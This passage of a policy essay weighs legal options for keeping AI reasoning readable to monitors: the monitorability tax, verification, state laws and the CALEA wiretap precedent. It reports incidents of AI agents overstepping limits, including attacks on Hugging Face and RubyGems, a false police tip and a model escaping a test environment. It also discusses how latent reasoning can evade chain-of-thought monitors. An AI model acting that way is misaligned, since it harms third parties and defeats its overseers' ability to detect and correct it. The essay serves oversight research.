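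So far, California has trusted developers more than it has verified their claims. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, and want the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat the level of detail in frameworks as an undecided design choice. For readable reasoning, this choice is probably the most important one, because a developer writing a sufficiently detailed framework would have to explain how far its safety case depends on reading the model's reasoning. New York has already moved in that direction by requiring developers to describe their practices "in detail". Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI, and another now works at the California office that receives the incident reports.

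### Who could require more

New York could go furthest without a new statute. Its office within the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that serve safety and transparency. It also decides what information goes into the registration statement that a large developer must keep current to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The office could probably use these powers to ask for monitorability test results, or for a measure of how much reasoning a model does outside its text. Illinois's emergency management agency has similar control over its own form. But neither statute provides for rejecting a company because of its answers, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*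 (2026) reports that registration has opened in New York and that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

A design mandate would need new legislation. Hochul has said that New York could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). California's SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a way to shut their models down, and critics attacked that requirement (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law.

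A mandate for readable reasoning would be more intrusive than a mandate for a kill switch, because engineers can build a kill switch for a model that reasons in any form. But most frontier developers' models still produce a readable chain of thought, so the mandate would match current industry practice. If CSIS is right about which bills succeed, the mandate's chances will get worse as developers move to latent reasoning.

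The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed under a September White House accord to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could include monitorability. State law might then give those standards some force. All three state laws require a developer to describe in its framework how it incorporates national standards and industry-consensus best practices. If a developer wrote the accord's standards into its framework as commitments, a state attorney general could sue it for breaking those commitments.

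The federal government could also buy only models with readable reasoning. This would bind only companies that wanted the contracts, and a developer might build a separate model for the government. However, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract.

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could pursue a company that advertised monitoring it didn't carry out. It would have difficulty using that power to make a rule about how models reason. Congress could pass such a rule, but Senator Van Hollen's letter about Astra asked only for a risk assessment.

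### Pre-emption and the First Amendment

Congress can also pre-empt state laws, displacing them with federal law. *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook* (Hodges, 2025) recounts the attempts up to December 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a measure to restrain state AI laws, and a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed. President Trump then signed an executive order meant to restrain some state laws until Congress acted. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, but CSIS says the government's stated goal is a federal framework that pre-empts the states, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress displaced the state laws without addressing reasoning, New York's office could lose its power to ask about it.

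The First Amendment limits what a government can force a company to say. Hattingh thinks disclosure laws can satisfy it if they require factual, non-ideological commercial information reasonably related to safety. A score on a monitorability test fits that description fairly well. A duty to explain why a loss of monitorability is acceptable is more open to challenge, because it requires a judgement. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech.

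A design mandate would raise a less familiar question, whether requiring a developer's model to write out its reasoning compels speech. The developer could argue that it does, and the state could reply that a chain of thought most customers never see is a product safety feature. Vague wording would make the mandate easier to attack under either view. Hattingh notes that clear standards help a law survive a due process challenge, and "reasoning in natural language" is not yet a clear standard.

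### Neutrality as an argument against AI law

In Europe, people mostly argue about which kinds of technology a law should name, while some American commentators use technology neutrality to argue that there should be no AI law at all. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the think tank AEI, calls "artificial intelligence" a marketing term that legislators cannot define, and challenges readers to exclude an ordinary light switch from Colorado's definition. It argues that the law should punish bad outcomes whatever tool caused them, because technologies change quickly and human interests do not. Killing, for example, is already illegal whether the killer uses a hammer or a computer. It also argues that delaying AI would probably cause more deaths than a law like New York's would prevent, though it gives no figures.

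The objection about definitions is weak against the three frontier laws. They define an AI model almost as broadly as Colorado does, but their threshold of 10²⁶ operations excludes almost everything that definition covers, including light switches. The harm that delay might cause is a more serious objection, although it applies more strongly to a rule that holds back a model than to one that requires a report.

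Hodges, who works on technology policy at the conservative Heritage Foundation, replies that general laws and lawsuits mostly apply after someone has been harmed. He compares relying on them to abolishing seat belt and traffic light laws because reckless violence is already illegal. He also argues that companies can easily exploit abstract rules, and that states can respond to new dangers long before Congress does. His main examples are chatbots that harm children, but the argument about timing is stronger for catastrophic risks, since no court can undo a disaster that kills hundreds of people. A court would also need evidence of why the model acted as it did, and latent reasoning would make that evidence harder to find.

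The seat belt comparison supports making rules before harm occurs, but it doesn't settle what kind of rule to make. A crash test requirement also protects people in advance, and it leaves the car's design to the manufacturer. Someone can therefore reject AEI's position and still oppose a mandate for readable reasoning. SB 53 singles out AI but treats every architecture alike, so it is implementation-neutral in Reed's terms. A reasoning mandate would give up that neutrality too, and could lose the support of people who accept SB 53 because it leaves design to developers.

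## The proposal to require readable reasoning and its cost to developers

The laws of the European Union and the three states let developers choose how their models reason. The most developed proposal for limiting that freedom appeared in September 2025, a year before Astra, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* by Delaney, Guest and Araujo. The paper describes the competitive pressure to give up readable reasoning as a coordination problem that agreements or laws could help solve.

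The three work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Their choice of policy depends on the monitorability tax, the extra cost or lost capability that a developer accepts to keep a model monitorable. They compare this tax with the benefit to society of being able to monitor the model.

### Matching the policy to the tax

If keeping models' chains of thought monitorable costs companies little, they could promise each other to do it, and no legislature would have to define any terms. But any company could leave the agreement when keeping it became expensive. An agreement among competitors not to use a cheaper technology may also draw antitrust scrutiny, which a government rule would largely avoid.

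Domestic policy is needed when the monitorability tax is higher. A national or state government could require every sufficiently advanced model in its jurisdiction to have a monitorable chain of thought (CoT). It could also buy only models whose CoT reaches a set level of monitorability. Developers could still sell other models to other customers, so the procurement rule works best where the government is a large customer or the tax is modest.

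A government might avoid either step for fear that frontier research would move overseas or that its own industry would fall behind. An international agreement would then be necessary. The IAPS team thinks such an agreement would be difficult but possible if the United States and China both concluded that CoT monitoring was essential to safety and in their mutual interest.

The domestic rule combines a design mandate with an outcome requirement. "Monitorable" describes an outcome that a developer could achieve in more than one way, while "chain of thought" names a technique. The rule does not have to mention natural language, so a CoT that mixed English with mathematical notation could pass if a monitor could follow it. A model that reasoned in vectors would probably fail even if its developer had an excellent decoder, because it would have no CoT to test. The team intended this, and concentrated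 on architectures without a CoT because researchers find vectors so hard to interpret. A looped model still writes a CoT, so whether it passed would depend on the score the government required, and nobody has yet proposed a number.

Delaney and colleagues also recommend three steps that they think are worth taking whatever the size of the tax. Developers should improve their monitorability tests and publish the results. Governments should build the means to verify compliance before they need them. Outside researchers should work on ways to monitor and control the next generation of architectures, in case the effort to preserve the present one fails. The last recommendation partly answers the worry about lock-in, because it would keep people working on tools for reading vectors while a mandate kept vector-reasoning models off the market.

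Some people who value readable reasoning are not eager to require it by law. Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 position paper and now at OpenAI, said in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that most policy interventions in this area involve complex trade-offs.

### What other advocates ask for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) shows what the industry has been willing to recommend to itself. The forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published the brief in January, about seven months before the reports about Astra. Under its four norms, developers should publish monitorability evaluations, avoid training CoTs to "look nice", and use monitorability scores when they choose algorithms, data and architectures. They should also prefer architectures that need a CoT for serial reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before.

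The norm on architecture is the closest any industry document comes to a design rule. It favours one family of designs over another, though it does not mention natural language. The preference lasts only until interpretability methods (ways of working out what a model's internal numbers mean) "provide similar levels of insight". A legislator worried about lock-in could adopt the same condition.

The norm is not binding, however, and it begins with the words "All else equal", a condition that isn't met when a design would save a company a great deal of money. The brief's example of a change that a developer might turn down is one that would slightly increase capability while making the CoT much more illegible. The brief therefore supports making a small sacrifice for readable reasoning but gives little guidance about a large one. It adds that other considerations may override several of its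 recommendations.

People outside the companies had understood the commitment to be firmer. After the first reports about Astra, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry" (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*). OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Both positions are compatible with the forum's wording. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance team and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Kokotajlo thought political will would not be enough without "thoughtful technical specifications".

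In *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay on the DeepMind Institute's website, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind argue that a model's chain of thought is a window through which people can watch for scheming and deception, and that "we must strive to keep that window open". A voluntary promise, a disclosure duty or a mandate could each serve that aim. Like the IAPS rule, the aim refers to a technique, in this case the chain of thought. The institute publishes essays as their authors' views and not as Google's official position, so this one does not commit the company to anything.

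In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) start from accountability, listing incidents from 2026 in which AI agents acted without permission. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies. Their principle is that gains in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". Scrutability is broader than readable English, since a model that reasoned in vectors would be scrutable if investigators could reliably work out afterwards what it had been doing.

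The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports the accountability argument. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together what had happened. AISI likewise counts understanding an incident afterwards as part of oversight. This use of a CoT is less demanding than live monitoring because investigators have weeks to study it and can tolerate false alarms that would make a live monitor unusable.

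Lawmakers could also require developers to keep records of a model's reasoning, which would cost little. Kahn describes Prefix Sliding, a technique that keeps the user's prompt and the last several thousand reasoning tokens while the model works, and discards many of the tokens in between. A developer using it could presumably save the text before discarding it, at the cost of some storage. The requirement would not stop a company from moving its model's reasoning out of text, but while the text exists, it would preserve evidence that none of the three state laws requires developers to keep.

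Redwood Research asks companies to report on their architectures and to publish a policy explaining which designs they think could greatly increase latent reasoning, what evidence would persuade them that such a design was safe to monitor, and how they weigh performance against monitorability. Companies would also disclose roughly what fraction of their research computing and staff goes into such designs. Under this proposal, OpenAI would have to explain the "limit" on further losses that it has left undefined, but it would not have to keep any particular kind of reasoning.

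### Checking that developers comply

Each of the IAPS mechanisms needs a way to verify compliance, because a company that believed its rivals were cheating would soon stop accepting the disadvantage of keeping its models' reasoning readable. A model can write a fluent chain of thought (CoT) while doing a great deal of computation that doesn't appear in it, so an inspector has to learn something about the model's architecture as well as read the text.

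Under a voluntary agreement, the inspector would depend on the company's cooperation. Redwood Research's plan for interviews and whistleblowing would help, and its proposal also guards against misleading measurements. A company would publish its method for measuring how much hidden reasoning its architecture allows, apply the same method to models with public weights, and report its own result as a multiple of theirs. Outsiders could then repeat the calculation on the public models and check whether the method was fair without seeing the company's secret design.

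Redwood Research suggests a second check that needs no access to the architecture, which is to compare how fast a company's models improve without a CoT with how fast they improve overall. If ability without a CoT rises far more than usual for a given gain in general ability, something has changed. *Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) applies an informal version of this check to the UK AISI's mathematics test. Mowshowitz would have expected a time horizon of five to nine minutes without a CoT, based on Astra's general capability. AISI measured about 31 minutes, three to six times as long. Leaked test problems or a change in training could also explain the jump, so a regulator could use such a result to justify an inspection, but not to prove that a company had broken a rule.

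A domestic regulator could compel an inspection, as the European Commission already can, but a treaty would need more. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario for an arms control deal between the United States and China, relies on what it calls total research transparency. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains that everyone could see anything that one AI researcher can see, including training code and architecture designs, and could run any experiment that a researcher inside a company could run. If one side disliked what the other was doing, the two would discuss it and might agree on a ban.

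A switch to latent reasoning would be very hard to hide under those terms. Cotra recommends the plan but calls the degree of transparency "truly radical". A narrower treaty on readable reasoning might require less transparency, but inspectors would still have to learn facts about architecture that American developers can currently redact from the documents they publish at home.

### How large the tax might be

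Nobody has measured the tax on a frontier model, and the published figures compare different things.

The Coconut experiments of 2024 compared latent reasoning with written reasoning in GPT-2. On school mathematics problems, the version that wrote out its reasoning produced about 25 tokens per answer and got 42.9 per cent right, while Coconut used about 8 steps and got 34.1 per cent right. On logic puzzles that required planning, Coconut used about 14 steps against 49 for written reasoning, and got 97 per cent right against 77.5. Latent reasoning therefore cut the number of steps by a factor of three or more in both tests, but raised accuracy only on the puzzles. GPT-2 is too small for either result to predict much about a frontier model.

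The looped model of Geiping and colleagues had 3.5 billion parameters, and its scores on some tests kept improving until it used as much computation per token as an ordinary model with about 50 billion. The operator has fewer parameters to store, but each loop still takes computation. A looped model is cheaper to run only if it matches a bigger model with fewer operations or writes fewer tokens to reach its answer.

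More recent work suggests that it often can. Kahn reports that looped transformers have matched standard ones in studies while using 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. If a new design saves a fraction s of the computation, a company that keeps the old one pays

tax = 1 / (1 − s)

times as much for the same result. A saving of 50 per cent gives a tax of 2, and a saving of 90 per cent gives a tax of 10. The range is so wide that it covers both a burden that companies might share and one that would probably break any agreement.

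Those figures measure the saving developers would lose by giving up loops, which only a ban on looping would require. A rule that required readable reasoning but allowed some looping would let them keep part of the saving. The figures also do not describe Astra. OpenAI has published no comparison of Astra with and without loops, and the saving may be well below the range in the studies if OpenAI limited looping as its researchers say. Astra uses fewer reasoning tokens than its predecessor, which makes it cheaper to run at a given price per token, but better training could also explain the reduction.

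Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, write that models that abandon written reasoning have attracted recent research interest mainly because they cost less to run. But the two systems they tested, Coconut and the similar CODI, are far less capable than frontier models.

The tax could also be close to zero for some new designs. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, refines a whole stretch of text over several passes, whereas an ordinary model writes one token after another, so DiffusionGemma does more latent computation. Yet Engels, McDougall and colleagues found in *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* that it is about as monitorable as Gemma 4, a standard model. A law that banned every increase in latent computation would forbid such a design and gain little safety.

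In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a "monitorability tax" that applies to ordinary models. They compared a large model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that reasoned for longer. The smaller model could match the larger one's performance and was easier to monitor, but it needed more inference compute (the computation used to run a trained model). OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" to mean only this extra compute, whereas the IAPS team includes every cost to the developer.

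To see how the cost arises, suppose the smaller model costs half as much per token but writes five times as many tokens. Each answer then costs 2.5 times as much. A company that used the smaller model only for the riskiest tenth of its work would raise its average cost by much less:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1.15

This is a 15 per cent increase. A requirement limited to dangerous uses, such as work on the developer's own security systems, might therefore be affordable even if it adds a lot to the cost of each task it covers. However, the developer would need to know in advance which tasks were dangerous, and the requirement would not cover a model that misbehaved during routine work.

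Longer-term estimates are only guesses. The IAPS team asked a miscellaneous group of technically minded AI safety people how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The median respondent's median estimate was ten times, with huge variance. One member of the IAPS team guessed that if the advantage exceeded about three times, latent reasoning would probably be adopted despite any agreement against it.

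Together, the two numbers are weak evidence that coordination will eventually fail. The respondents were an informal sample of people who work on safety. They may know less about architecture than the engineers who build frontier models, and they answered a year before Astra. The threshold of three is one person's tentative guess.

A tax can also be expressed as a delay. If better methods make AI g times as efficient each year, a tax of T sets a company back by

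years = log T / log g

With efficiency doubling every year, a tax of 1.25 delays a developer by about four months, a tax of 3 by about 19 months, and a tax of 10 by about 40 months. A company might accept a four-month delay for the sake of safety, but it would be unlikely to survive a 40-month delay that its rivals did not share.

### One company complies, then all do

The invented figures below show why companies may be able to bear a tax under a law but not under a promise. Customers buy one billion AI tasks a year from two companies, A and B, and would pay up to $6 for each. Each task costs $1 in staff and other expenses, plus computing, which costs $1 if the model reasons in latents and $3 if it reasons readably. The tax is the ratio of these computing costs, which is 3. When the companies have equal costs, they split the market and charge $1 above cost.

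| | Price per task | A's profit per year | B's profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep readable reasoning | $5.00 | $500 million | $500 million |
| Only A keeps it | $3.90 | $0 | $1.9 billion |
| Neither keeps it | $3.00 | $500 million | $500 million |

If only A keeps readable reasoning, each task costs A $4 and B $2. B can then charge $3.90, take every customer and still make $1.90 on each task. A would also earn more by switching if B had kept readable reasoning. Each company does better by abandoning readable reasoning whatever the other does, but if both abandon it, they earn the same as if both had kept it.

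A law that binds both companies therefore costs them nothing in this example. Their customers pay $2 more per task, or $2 billion a year in total. The law is worth having if monitoring prevents at least $2 billion worth of harm a year. A voluntary agreement could produce the same result, but each company could gain $1.4 billion a year by breaking it first.

In actual markets, a developer with higher costs can keep some customers, because some will pay extra for a model they can audit and companies also compete on quality and reputation. With a tax of 1.1, A's cost per task would be only 5 per cent above B's, and A might keep most of its business. With a tax of 10, the computing alone would cost $10 per task, which is more than any customer will pay, so the tasks would go undone even if the law bound everyone. Society would lose the $4 billion of value that the tasks could have created at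 latent prices, and companies and their customers would lobby for repeal.

The tax could also rise over time. *Why OpenAI's Astra could make AI doom harder to prevent* warns that competition may push developers to keep adding internal reasoning for as long as it improves their models. An agreement reached when the tax was 1.1 would then become harder to maintain each year, even if no one had decided to break it.

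### Foreign and open-weight competitors

A national law cannot bind every seller. Suppose half of the billion tasks are for customers abroad, and a foreign company whose model reasons in latents sells to them at $3.90. A and B, both bound by the law at home, keep only their domestic customers, and each company's profit falls from $500 million to $250 million. Domestic customers are safer from misbehaving models, but foreign customers use the rival's unmonitored model, which could spread beyond the country where it was sold if it escaped its developer's control.

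The legislature could apply the law only to models companies sell at home. A and B could then offer a latent model abroad and recover their lost sales, but they would be building the systems the law was meant to prevent. The legislature could instead cover everything domestic companies develop, which would prevent this but give them a reason to move their research overseas. Because both options have drawbacks, the IAPS team turns to an international agreement.

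The delay matters to governments as much as the lost profit. Assuming efficiency doubles yearly, a country whose companies are a year ahead would fall about seven months behind if only its companies faced a tax of 3. Legislators who regard AI as a matter of national security are unlikely to accept that. Pachocki, whose company would face the same problem, has warned about a race into unmonitorability and called for international coordination.

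Competition with China gives American developers another reason to prefer latent reasoning. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the stronger model's written reasoning is especially useful for this. Kahn notes that the US government and American companies have accused Chinese companies of distilling frontier models, and that reasoning hidden inside the model is harder to copy. Developers who keep it readable could give up some of that protection. The loss would be smaller than it seems, though, because developers can already hide the raw text and show customers a summary. A mandate would only need to make the reasoning readable to monitors and inspectors.

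A requirement for readable reasoning would be hard to enforce on open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can download and run them privately. If the developer is abroad, a regulator may be able to penalise only the businesses and cloud companies that host the model. A cap on looping would be especially hard to enforce, since the operator of a model like that of Geiping and colleagues can choose the number of loops at run time. However, the architecture is published along with the weights, so an inspector can see at once whether the model is capable of latent reasoning, which nobody can do for Astra from the outside.

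Foreign developers may choose to keep their models' reasoning readable. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, worked to make the chain of thought of its open-weight model R1 more readable. Readable reasoning helps developers in any country find faults in their own models, and this benefit at least partly offsets the burden of producing it.

### What happens when the rule ends

The IAPS team also considered an argument that a temporary rule could do more harm than no rule. If governments held back latent reasoning for a few years and the agreement then collapsed, companies would rush to apply their accumulated computing power to the newly permitted architectures, and capabilities could jump suddenly. If latent reasoning were ten times as efficient by then, the jump would equal more than three years of progress at a rate of one doubling a year. Without the rule, developers would have spread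 the same gain over many releases, so monitors and safety researchers could have adapted to each one.

Supporters reply that the delay gives researchers a few more years of insight into how AI systems think. Researchers could study models that they still partly understand, use them for high-stakes safety research, and place them in control arrangements that assume they might misbehave. If researchers found a reliable way to read vectors in that time, the eventual jump would be much less dangerous. The author who set out both sides was undecided but guessed that it was worth trying to preserve the CoT.

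Events since then have weakened the reply somewhat. A rule about architecture provides years of insight only if the CoT stays informative for that long under an unchanged architecture. According to Kahn, Pachocki expects CoT monitoring to become more difficult for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Mowshowitz thinks that if growing capability alone explains Astra's decline, CoT monitoring is unlikely to last another year unless someone finds a way to improve it. On that view, a mandate would still leave the risk of a jump at the end but would provide much less understanding in the meantime. The case for the mandate is stronger if looping contributed more to the decline than OpenAI believes, or if changes in training can restore what Astra lost.

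The scope of the rule affects the size of the jump. If it bans only the deployment of latent reasoning, companies can perfect prototypes in the laboratory and release them on the day the ban ends. If it also covers research, companies will start further behind, but safety researchers will have had no advanced latent models to practise on. A compromise would be to license small research models and inspect anything near the frontier.

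A sunset clause makes the problem worse because every company knows when the restriction will end and can prepare for it. A legislature could instead relax the limit in stages. If each stage let developers double their efficiency gain from latent reasoning, a tenfold gain would take four stages, and the regulator could delay the next stage whenever monitors failed to keep up. The legislature would have to write these stages into the original law, because they would be much harder to agree on in a crisis.

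## The US wiretap-capability law, which fixes an outcome and leaves the design open

An outcome requirement for AI reasoning would have a precedent in the U.S. Congress's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA, 1994). The Act requires phone companies to run networks that police can tap with a court order, but lets the companies decide how to build them.

### The taps that stopped working

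Police once had little need for such a law. As the House Judiciary Committee explained in *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), older wired networks had natural access points where officers could isolate a suspect's calls with minimal help from the phone company. Since 1970 companies had been required to assist with authorised taps, but no court had decided whether they also had to design their networks so that a tap would work.

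Mobile phones and new calling features made that question urgent. The FBI gave Congress details of 183 cases in which technology had hindered authorised surveillance. In 54 of them, the mobile network could not handle enough intercepts at once, and in 33, agents could not capture the dialled digits at the same time as the audio. The break-up of the Bell telephone monopoly had also increased the number of companies that police had to negotiate with.

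AI law has a similar gap. The European Commission can demand access to a model, but the AI Act does not require the developer to build one whose reasoning the Commission could follow.

### Who decides what under the Act

Section 103 of CALEA requires phone companies to have four capabilities. A company must be able to isolate one customer's communications so that the government can intercept them. It must be able to supply call-identifying information, such as the numbers dialled, if that information is reasonably available. It must be able to deliver both in a form that the government can send to another location. And it must be able to do so unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of communications that the wiretap order does not cover.

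The same section does not let law enforcement agencies require a specific design or prohibit a company from adopting a service or feature. Industry bodies write the technical standards, and a company that follows a published standard counts as compliant, a rule lawyers call a safe harbour. Where no standard exists, a company can still launch a service, but it must find its own way to provide the four capabilities.

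Anyone who thinks a standard is deficient can petition the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to write a better one. The FCC's version must be cost-effective, protect privacy, limit the cost to residential customers, encourage new technology and give companies reasonable time to comply.

A company can also ask the FCC to rule that compliance is not "reasonably achievable" for a particular piece of equipment. The FCC then weighs factors that include public safety, privacy, cost, competition and the company's finances. If the FCC agrees, the government can pay the extra cost. If it doesn't pay, the law treats the company as compliant. Equipment installed by 1 January 1995 stayed exempt until the government paid for the changes or the company replaced or substantially upgraded it. Congress authorised $500 million for these payments.

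The Act does not require a phone company to decrypt a customer's messages unless the company supplied the encryption and has the information to undo it. It also entirely exempts "information services", a category that includes electronic messaging.

### Seven years of argument over a standard

The FBI expected the first standard to take about a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. The Telecommunications Industry Association adopted one in December 1997, more than three years after the Act passed. The FBI complained that the standard lacked nine capabilities, such as signals showing who had joined or left a conference call. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group, thought the standard went too far because it would show police which antenna a mobile phone was using. Both petitioned the FCC, which added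 six of the FBI's nine items in 1999.

In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), the D.C. Circuit threw out four of the six requirements that the FCC had added from the FBI's list. The Act defines call-identifying information as information that identifies the "origin, direction, destination, or termination" of a communication. The FCC had counted a call-waiting tone as an origin and a busy signal as a termination without explaining why. It also had not justified the expense. It estimated that the industry's standard would cost $916 million and the FBI's list another $414 million, and called the additions "not so exorbitant" as to rule them out. When the judges asked whether a 90 per cent increase would have been too much, the FCC's lawyer replied, "I suppose it is a line-drawing exercise."

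The court also held that Congress had given industry "the first crack at developing standards", so the FCC had to identify what was wrong with the industry's definitions before departing from them. The FCC reinstated all four items in April 2002, seven and a half years after the Act passed.

The law's open wording moved the dispute over design from Congress to a standards committee, a regulator and a court. A rule that AI reasoning must stay "monitorable" would probably cause a similar dispute over what that word means. Developers would want a definition that their current models meet, and safety researchers would want one that covers the failures they fear most.

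### What the money bought

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General audited the programme in *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006). After ten years and more than $450 million, the FBI estimated that only 10 to 20 per cent of switches (the machines that connect calls) in wired networks were compliant, compared with about 50 per cent of older mobile switches and 90 per cent of newer ones. The auditors could not vouch for these estimates, because companies had no duty to report whether they complied. Some companies may have risked not complying because they thought nobody would ask them for a wiretap.

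The auditors named the slow, litigated standards process as the main cause of the delay. The FCC prolonged the delay by repeatedly extending the deadline, and about 1,400 companies applied for more time in the first round alone. SBC, a large phone company, cited the Act's ban on dictating designs when it argued for an extension. It said that forcing the company to accept a Siemens product its engineers had rejected would amount to dictating its network architecture. An AI developer could make the same argument against a regulator that told it to run a model with fewer loops.

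The FBI never brought an enforcement case. Older equipment was legally compliant until the government paid to change it, and extensions covered the newer equipment. An industry representative took the lack of cases as proof that no important evidence was being lost. Local police told the auditors there were no cases because a hearing could take three months and they needed the tap immediately, so they used an older kind of tap instead.

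Where companies activated the software, it worked well. Officers no longer had to be at the switch, because the phone company could set up a tap remotely. But the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that a tap with CALEA features cost police about $2,200, compared with about $250 for a traditional one, and some agencies could not afford as many taps as they wanted. One phone company put its compliance cost at about $40 million.

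By then most surveillance had moved to mobile phones. Portable devices accounted for 88 per cent of court-authorised wiretaps in 2004, and the auditors questioned whether the FBI should spend its last $45 million on wired networks. The law's neutral wording had not stopped the government from spending money on a technology in decline.

### Broadband and internet calls

In March 2004 law enforcement agencies asked the FCC to apply CALEA to the internet. The Act covers any service that the FCC finds to be a replacement for a substantial portion of local telephone service, if coverage is in the public interest. In August 2005 the FCC used that clause to extend the Act to companies that provide broadband over their own facilities and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in June 2006.

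The best evidence for the outcome approach is that Congress did not have to change the law's wording, because the four capabilities made as much sense for data packets as for copper wires. But the extension was no faster overall than the opening of the GSM band, since companies had until 14 May 2007 to comply, more than three years after the petition.

The Act's scope became outdated faster than its requirements did. In 2004 the FCC ruled that Free World Dialup, which let its members talk to each other directly over the internet, was an exempt information service. Whether police could count on being able to tap a service therefore depended on how closely it resembled the telephone system. A rule on AI reasoning could have the same problem if it covered only "language models" and developers moved to another kind of system.

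The FCC was stricter with broadband and VoIP providers than it had been with the phone companies. It made them pay for compliance on equipment installed after 1 January 1995, and it limited deadline extensions to equipment deployed before October 1998, which was too early to help most broadband providers. The FCC (2006) also required interim progress reports, which the phone companies had never had to file. But three months before the deadline, Davis Wright Tremaine's *VoIP and Broadband Internet Access Providers Face Approaching Compliance Deadlines Under CALEA* (2007) warned that providers might have no safe-harbour standard to follow and no equipment to buy that met one.

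In 2003, the FBI stopped taking an active part in the industry group writing these standards for wireless broadband. It had only one vote and was frustrated that the group had rejected its proposals several times. Some companies still built to the group's standard because it was the only official one for packet data.

### The 2024 intrusions

A system that can isolate any customer's calls is also useful to spies. In September 2024 news broke that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had hacked American phone and internet companies. The group breached at least eight, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). EPIC, a privacy group, says in *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) that the hackers gained access to wiretap and data requests made under CALEA. Such requests could show a foreign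 government whom American investigators were watching. A letter to the FCC's chairman, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), cites US officials as saying that the intrusion also let China "geolocate millions of individuals".

The FCC says the hackers exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. They therefore probably did not get in through CALEA's access points, but those access points made the networks more valuable targets. Biden administration officials, quoted by The Record, thought basic security practices would have made the campaign "far riskier, harder and costlier".

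CALEA has a security clause, Section 105, which requires companies to ensure that nobody can activate an interception within their switching premises without lawful authority and an employee's involvement. In January 2025 the FCC interpreted this as a duty to secure the whole network. It withdrew that interpretation in November, after a change of administration. It said that the clause covers only the switching premises and that the FCC could not enforce the statute without first making rules. It preferred to rely on security measures the companies had agreed to take.

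Records of AI reasoning would attract thieves too. They can contain customers' private data, and competitors could use them to train their own models. A rule on monitorability would be safer if developers ran the monitors and kept the records, with inspectors testing on site, than if a government agency had a standing connection to every model. The rule should also set security duties for the records from the start, since the FCC found little basis for such duties in CALEA thirty years after it passed.

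### The same parts in an AI rule

CALEA's drafters were not thinking about AI, but most of the Act's parts have a plausible counterpart.

| Part of CALEA | Counterpart for AI reasoning |
|---|---|
| Four interception capabilities | Monitors can detect listed kinds of misbehaviour, and investigators can reconstruct incidents |
| Ban on dictating designs | The regulator cannot require natural language or forbid looping |
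| Safe harbour | A developer that follows a published standard counts as compliant |
| Petitions to the FCC | Outside researchers can ask the regulator to replace a weak standard |
| "Reasonably achievable" test | The regulator can excuse a developer if monitoring a model would cost too much |
| Payment for older equipment | The government pays to make existing models monitorable, or exempts them until developers replace them |
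| Encryption clause | A developer is not responsible for reasoning that a customer has hidden |

The safe harbour is the most useful part of the law to borrow. A standard could specify how to keep a chain of thought readable and informative, and a developer that followed it would be as certain of complying as under a design mandate. A developer with a good way of reading vectors could ignore the standard and show directly that it met the law's requirements. When the standard became outdated, an industry body could replace it without new legislation.

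The drawback is that companies would write the test they had to pass. They might require only fluent English, which may not be informative. The regulator would therefore need the power to replace a weak standard without waiting for a petition. An interim standard should apply during any dispute so that nobody gains by prolonging it.

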